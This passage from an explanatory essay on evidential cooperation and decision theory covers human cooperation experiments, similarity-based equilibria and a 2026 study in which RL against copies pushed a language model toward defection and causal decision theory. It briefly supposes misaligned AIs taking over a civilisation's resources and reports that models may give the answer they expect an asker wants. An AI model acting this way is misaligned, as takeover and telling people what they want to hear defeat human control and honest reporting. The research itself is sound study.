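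Ruth can't make either description correct by preferring it. Oesterheld's rule that an agent's choice is evidence only about agents who respond to the same reasons suggests a way to decide between them. Ruth should ask whether she would choose the same way if she loved art and had the chance to fund a hospital. If her choice would be the same in both cases, whether she keeps the commitment or breaks it, her values play no part in the decision, and it is about as much evidence about art lovers as about agents who share her values. If the thought of neglected suffering tempts her to break the commitment, her choice is mainly evidence about agents who feel that temptation. A person may find this hard to answer honestly, and the answer could differ between someone who follows a rule and someone who weighs each case separately.

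An updateless agent would avoid the problem by funding the archive because that was part of the policy that looked best a year ago. But Ruth benefits from this only if enough art lovers are updateless too. An agent who can't bind herself in this way could try something cruder, such as spending time among people with other values in the hope of coming to care about them. Suppose this leads to the promised help one time in ten. The attempt then gains 45,000 units for Ruth's values with the influences in the first row, before subtracting the resources it takes, and loses 15,000 with those in the second.

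The critics expect the second result, because the more precisely Ruth specifies which steps to take, the fewer agents with other values face the same choice. They are also wary of irreversibly changing one's values based on an argument with so many uncertain steps. Unlike an ideal agent, people can't arrange to change back if the argument turns out to be confused.

The same disagreement appears in Finnveden's discussion of upside- and downside-focused longtermists. He notes that the argument for ECL is almost the same for both groups, so a longtermist's decision should be about equally strong evidence about each. But he also points out that most of what anyone knows about how people respond to such arguments comes from watching people respond. A longtermist's decision may then add information mainly about people who are especially like her in especially similar situations, and sharing her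 values may be an important part of being like her.

Finnveden remains quite uncertain. He suspects that his decisions are somewhat weaker evidence about people with other values than about people who share his, but not hugely weaker. Allowing for his uncertainty, he puts the ratio at 10% or more and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about the other group's values as about his own. At exactly 10%, he should help the other group when it gains more than ten times what he gives up, so he would decline Ruth's exchange of 1 unit for 3. At the 83% in the first row, he would help when the other group gains more than 1.2 units for each unit he gives up.

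### Humans and AI systems

Finnveden would be surprised if ECL implied that people should give the values of a random alien civilisation more than half the weight of their own. He thinks it is even more speculative that ECL gives people a reason to help distant misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended. For that to hold, human choices would have to be evidence about what those systems choose, which seems less likely than with aliens, partly because AI minds probably differ more from ours.

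The answers at the two levels of description differ even more here. A person and a misaligned AI could both consider committing to help other cooperators, and an AI that understood the argument for ECL might find it as convincing as a person does. But their concrete choices would have almost nothing in common. The person might be able to affect what an AI will value if its makers fail to align it, while the AI might have taken over a civilisation's resources and be deciding whether to leave its makers a solar system to live in. Jim's argument gives another reason to doubt the correlation, since an AI built by a distant civilisation shares an origin with that civilisation and not with us.

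Finnveden doesn't think such a correlation, if it exists, would make work on aligning AI much less valuable. It might make it worthwhile to give AI systems certain inclinations in case they turn out to be misaligned, though he finds it hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm. In *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?*, which CLR's *Overview* of research on ECL lists under 2023, he offers some counterarguments to the idea that an agent learns from its own choices mostly about agents who share its values. He still thinks people are less likely to correlate with AIs than with other people.

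## What do experiments show about cooperation based on known similarity?

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends and expected most of them to cooperate. Each made one choice, to cooperate or defect, which counted against each of the other 19. With the payoffs described earlier, each friend would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15.

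Two of these players picked at random had only a 56% chance of having made the same choice. If correct reasoning leads to a single answer, at least six of them didn't reach it. But this result doesn't show how much influence they had over one another, because c depends on how unsure a player was beforehand about how the group would split.

The participants' reasons also varied. Sidney Nagel defected because he concluded that nothing he did could affect anyone else's choice. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown the value of cooperating in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single game. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. None of these three used the superrational argument,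 so by Oesterheld's rule their cooperation was little evidence about what someone who did use it would choose. One married couple also chose differently. Dorothy Denning defected and her husband Peter cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted.

Hofstadter told his friends in the letter that the players were all very bright, and about equally so. He later wished he had also told them that everyone would rely on reason alone. His friends therefore didn't meet his strict definition of superrational players, but they were in much the same position as someone who receives the donation-game letter and learns only that the others are rational.

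The group was easier to predict than its members. After seven calls, five friends had defected and two had cooperated, which suggested a final split of about 14 to 6, and the final split was exactly that. Hofstadter compares this to television networks forecasting an election from a few towns. In the Beta model, though, if a player with a uniform prior heard about those seven calls, their c would fall from one third to 0.1.

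### One's own choice as a sign

Some people act as if their choices were evidence about things they can't affect. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some students believed that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a strong heart and a long life, and others believed that tolerating it for less time was. Both groups tended to change how long they held out in the direction they believed was a good sign, although keeping an arm in cold water doesn't change what kind of heart a person has.

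Their second experiment dealt with voting. Participants imagined supporting one party in a close election and read one of two theories about what would decide it. In the first theory, the turnout of committed supporters was decisive, and in the second, unaligned voters were. Under the first theory only, a participant's own decision to vote was a sign that people like them would turn out too. Participants were more willing to vote under that theory, although a single vote would have the same effect under both. They were reporting what they would do in an imaginary election, so the result is weaker evidence about what people do in a real one.

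Joachim Krueger and colleagues argue that "social projection", the expectation that others resemble oneself, can lead even self-interested people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because they expect a partner to match their choice. It is hard to tell from a single game whether someone cooperated for this reason or because she already expected others to cooperate.

Jordan Robbins and Krueger combined earlier studies and found that people project much more strongly onto their own groups than onto others, where the effect is positive but small. This looks like a human counterpart of dilution. It would also make r, the ratio of influence across groups to influence within them, seem small to the people involved. However, these studies measure how similar people think others are to them, and members of two groups might reason more alike than either group believes.

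### Playing against one's past self

Actual similarity is harder to measure. A few people interested in ECL have tried to estimate an upper limit by testing how often they agree with themselves, assuming a stranger would agree with them less. Tobias Baumann picked 25 positions without an obvious best move from online chess games he had played in the previous month, and chose a move in each again. He had expected to match his earlier move about 80% of the time, but matched it in only 10 positions, or 40%.

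An Othello player later repeated the exercise with 144 positions from games played five years earlier. The old and new moves matched in 57% of them, and in 76% the old move was among those the player now found plausible. Some positions offer only a few legal moves, so the player also calculated a score that corrects for chance matches. The score was 0.41, where random moves would score about 0 and the maximum is 1.

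Jim expected readers to be confident that Alice's choice after lunch is linked to her choice before lunch. These results weaken the case for that confidence, at least for quick choices among several reasonable options. They may apply less to decisions that follow from an argument, since someone could reconstruct the argument and accept it again years later. Matching moves also don't establish influence, because two strong players will often find the same best move.

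### When players can see how similar they are

In all these cases, people had to guess how similar others were. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies players who receive a measurement of similarity instead. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by G. Each player submits a policy, which chooses for her after receiving one number, the difference between the two policies plus random noise.

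In the simplest version, a policy is a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise defects. The difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds, and each player receives that gap plus its own noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The first policy then cooperates when its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second when its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

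If both players submit a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player considers lowering hers to 0.9:

1. The gap between the policies becomes 0.1.
2. Her policy cooperates when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, or 80% of the time.
3. The other policy cooperates when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, or 90% of the time.
4. She saves 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and loses 0.1 × G.

If G is 3, she loses 0.3 by reducing her threshold, so she should keep it at 1. Any such reduction lowers her own cooperation by twice as much as the other player's, so mutual cooperation is stable if G is at least 2. An evidential influence of one half would give the same minimum for G, but here the influence is causal, because the policy she submits changes the number the other policy receives.

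Measuring similarity makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it. In other equilibria, the players share a lower threshold and cooperate only some of the time, or submit thresholds of zero or less and always defect.

The shape of the noise matters more than its scale. If the noise ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the players could multiply their thresholds by ten and behave exactly as before. But if the noise has no upper limit, it will sometimes exceed any threshold, so only a policy that cooperates with everyone would always cooperate. The other player would do better to defect against that policy, so full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. For example, with normally distributed noise and G at 2, the players cooperate at most half the time.

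Faked similarity is a more serious problem. Suppose each player can try to make the other's policy receive a difference of zero as input, and succeeds with probability s. With G at 3, a player who abandons full cooperation and always defects gains 1 and loses 3(1 − s) on average. Cooperation therefore breaks down if faking works more than two thirds of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitably contrived measure of difference, a signal with only two values can support any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure on her own. Some of these outcomes are unequal: with G at 2, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Under more natural measures, which treat both players alike and count copies as the most similar, the best equilibrium in games like this one gives both players the same payoff.

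If the signal never varies, only the equilibria of the original game remain, so both players defect. A bare class label is like such a signal. The donation-game letter describes the players as thinking alike whether its reader sends C or D, so defecting doesn't change how she is described. The label could support cooperation if she would lose it by deciding differently.

This doesn't refute someone who follows EDT and cooperates with members of her class. In the model, the people who submit the policies choose independently, and Oesterheld and colleagues take these people's perspective to avoid the dispute about Newcomb's problem. As with FairBot, even a follower of CDT could have reason to submit a cooperative policy. Someone who knows only the other agent's class still has to argue for cooperation from evidence or logical dependence.

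### What learning systems needed

Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate based on similarity. In their more complex prisoner's dilemma, a move is a function with ten inputs and three outputs, and a network cooperates more the closer its function is to a particular target. Each network receives a noisy measure of how different the two networks' policies are. Mutual cooperation gives each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gives each −5.

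The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.3. Cooperating with similar policies benefits a network only if the other network already does the same, and a network is very unlikely to start doing so by chance.

In another 28 runs, each network first practised against exact copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect when it was large. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they partly unlearned this when the pairs trained against each other. In 26 of the 28 runs, they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. So even with a direct measure of similarity, the networks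 needed to start with a tendency to cooperate with copies.

### Training a language model against its copies

Training can also remove such a tendency from a system that already has it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that get high scores. They wrote 32 one-shot games in which Kimi plays against another instance of itself with the same weights and prompt. In most of the games, cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the copy gets 2, though in some a lone defector gains 10. In one game, two market traders can each hold or slash their prices. In another, a player cooperates by mentioning a river in a haiku.

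For each game, Kimi produced groups of 16 replies. The researchers scored each reply by the average points it would earn against the others in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group average. If 90% of replies cooperate, a cooperating reply earns an average of 0.8 points and a defecting one earns 1.8, so training favours defection. Like CDT, this training compares options while treating the other players' choices as fixed.

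In the market trader scenario, Kimi held the price in sample replies from the start and midpoint of training, arguing that two identical models would choose alike. By the end of training, after 70 steps, it argued that slashing the price was better whatever the other trader did. If both copies reason this way, each earns 0 instead of 1.

Kimi's original cooperation wasn't clearly what EDT recommends. A language model's replies are partly random, so two copies with the same prompt can answer differently. A copy that doesn't know how often it cooperates is like a player in the Beta model. If a player gives up 1 point to give the other 2, EDT recommends cooperating only when c exceeds one half. Under a uniform prior c is one third, so EDT recommends defecting even against an identical copy. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, makes c exactly one half, so EDT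 is indifferent.

After the training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely, over 1,000 samples, to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. The researchers then used DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations such as Newcomb's problem and games between copies (described in Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Of these questions, 407 test whether a model can work out the right answer, and 130 ask about its attitudes. Random guessing would score 40% on the first set, according to the research group Epoch AI.

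On the attitude questions, about 32% of Kimi's answers that had agreed only with EDT (24 answers) changed to agreeing only with CDT, while two changed the other way. Kimi still got just under 90% of the first set of questions right, so it hadn't lost its understanding of the subject. The researchers chose an artificial setting to make the effect easy to observe, and don't know how large it would be in the training that companies use.

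### Does a shared theory bring shared choices?

The Kimi experiment suggests that a model's choices and its stated theory are connected, since training on choices changed the stated theory. But the connection was loose, because Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied across games with much the same structure, which the researchers had picked for that variation. Two copies of one model with the same views about decision theory might therefore choose differently if one read about market traders and the other about haiku.

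Rewording the question could also reverse Kimi's answer about the same choice. After training, it answered in 18 of 20 replies that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. When the researchers instead asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no all 20 times. In its reasoning, it usually came to agree with the forum.

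*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* also asked two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct. Each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. These are only stated preferences, since neither model played any games in this part of the study. A reader commented that the models might be giving the answer they expect someone asking about such a niche topic to want. In an informal test elsewhere, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, contrary to FDT, but took one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

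In other tests, models largely agreed in their answers. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested models from early 2026 on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The models took one box and chose to smoke, as FDT recommends. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a thesis in Latvian, collected 5,760 answers to problems like Newcomb's and found that on average 84% supported EDT. The models scored 94% on questions about EDT and 49% on questions about CDT, so some of their apparent preference for EDT might come from difficulty in applying CDT.

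In these tests, each model gives its own verdict, so they don't measure its influence over a different model. A more direct test would be to tell each of Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol only that the other prefers FDT, then have them play many differently worded prisoner's dilemmas. If they cooperated in the same games and defected in the others, that would be evidence that they have more in common than the label "prefers FDT". Cooperation in every game wouldn't be evidence for or against influence, because the choices wouldn't vary.

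People who accept the same decision theory can also disagree about what it recommends. Some commenters on the Kimi experiment generally favour FDT or similar theories but thought FDT would probably recommend defecting in those games, even though the games resemble the twins' dilemma.
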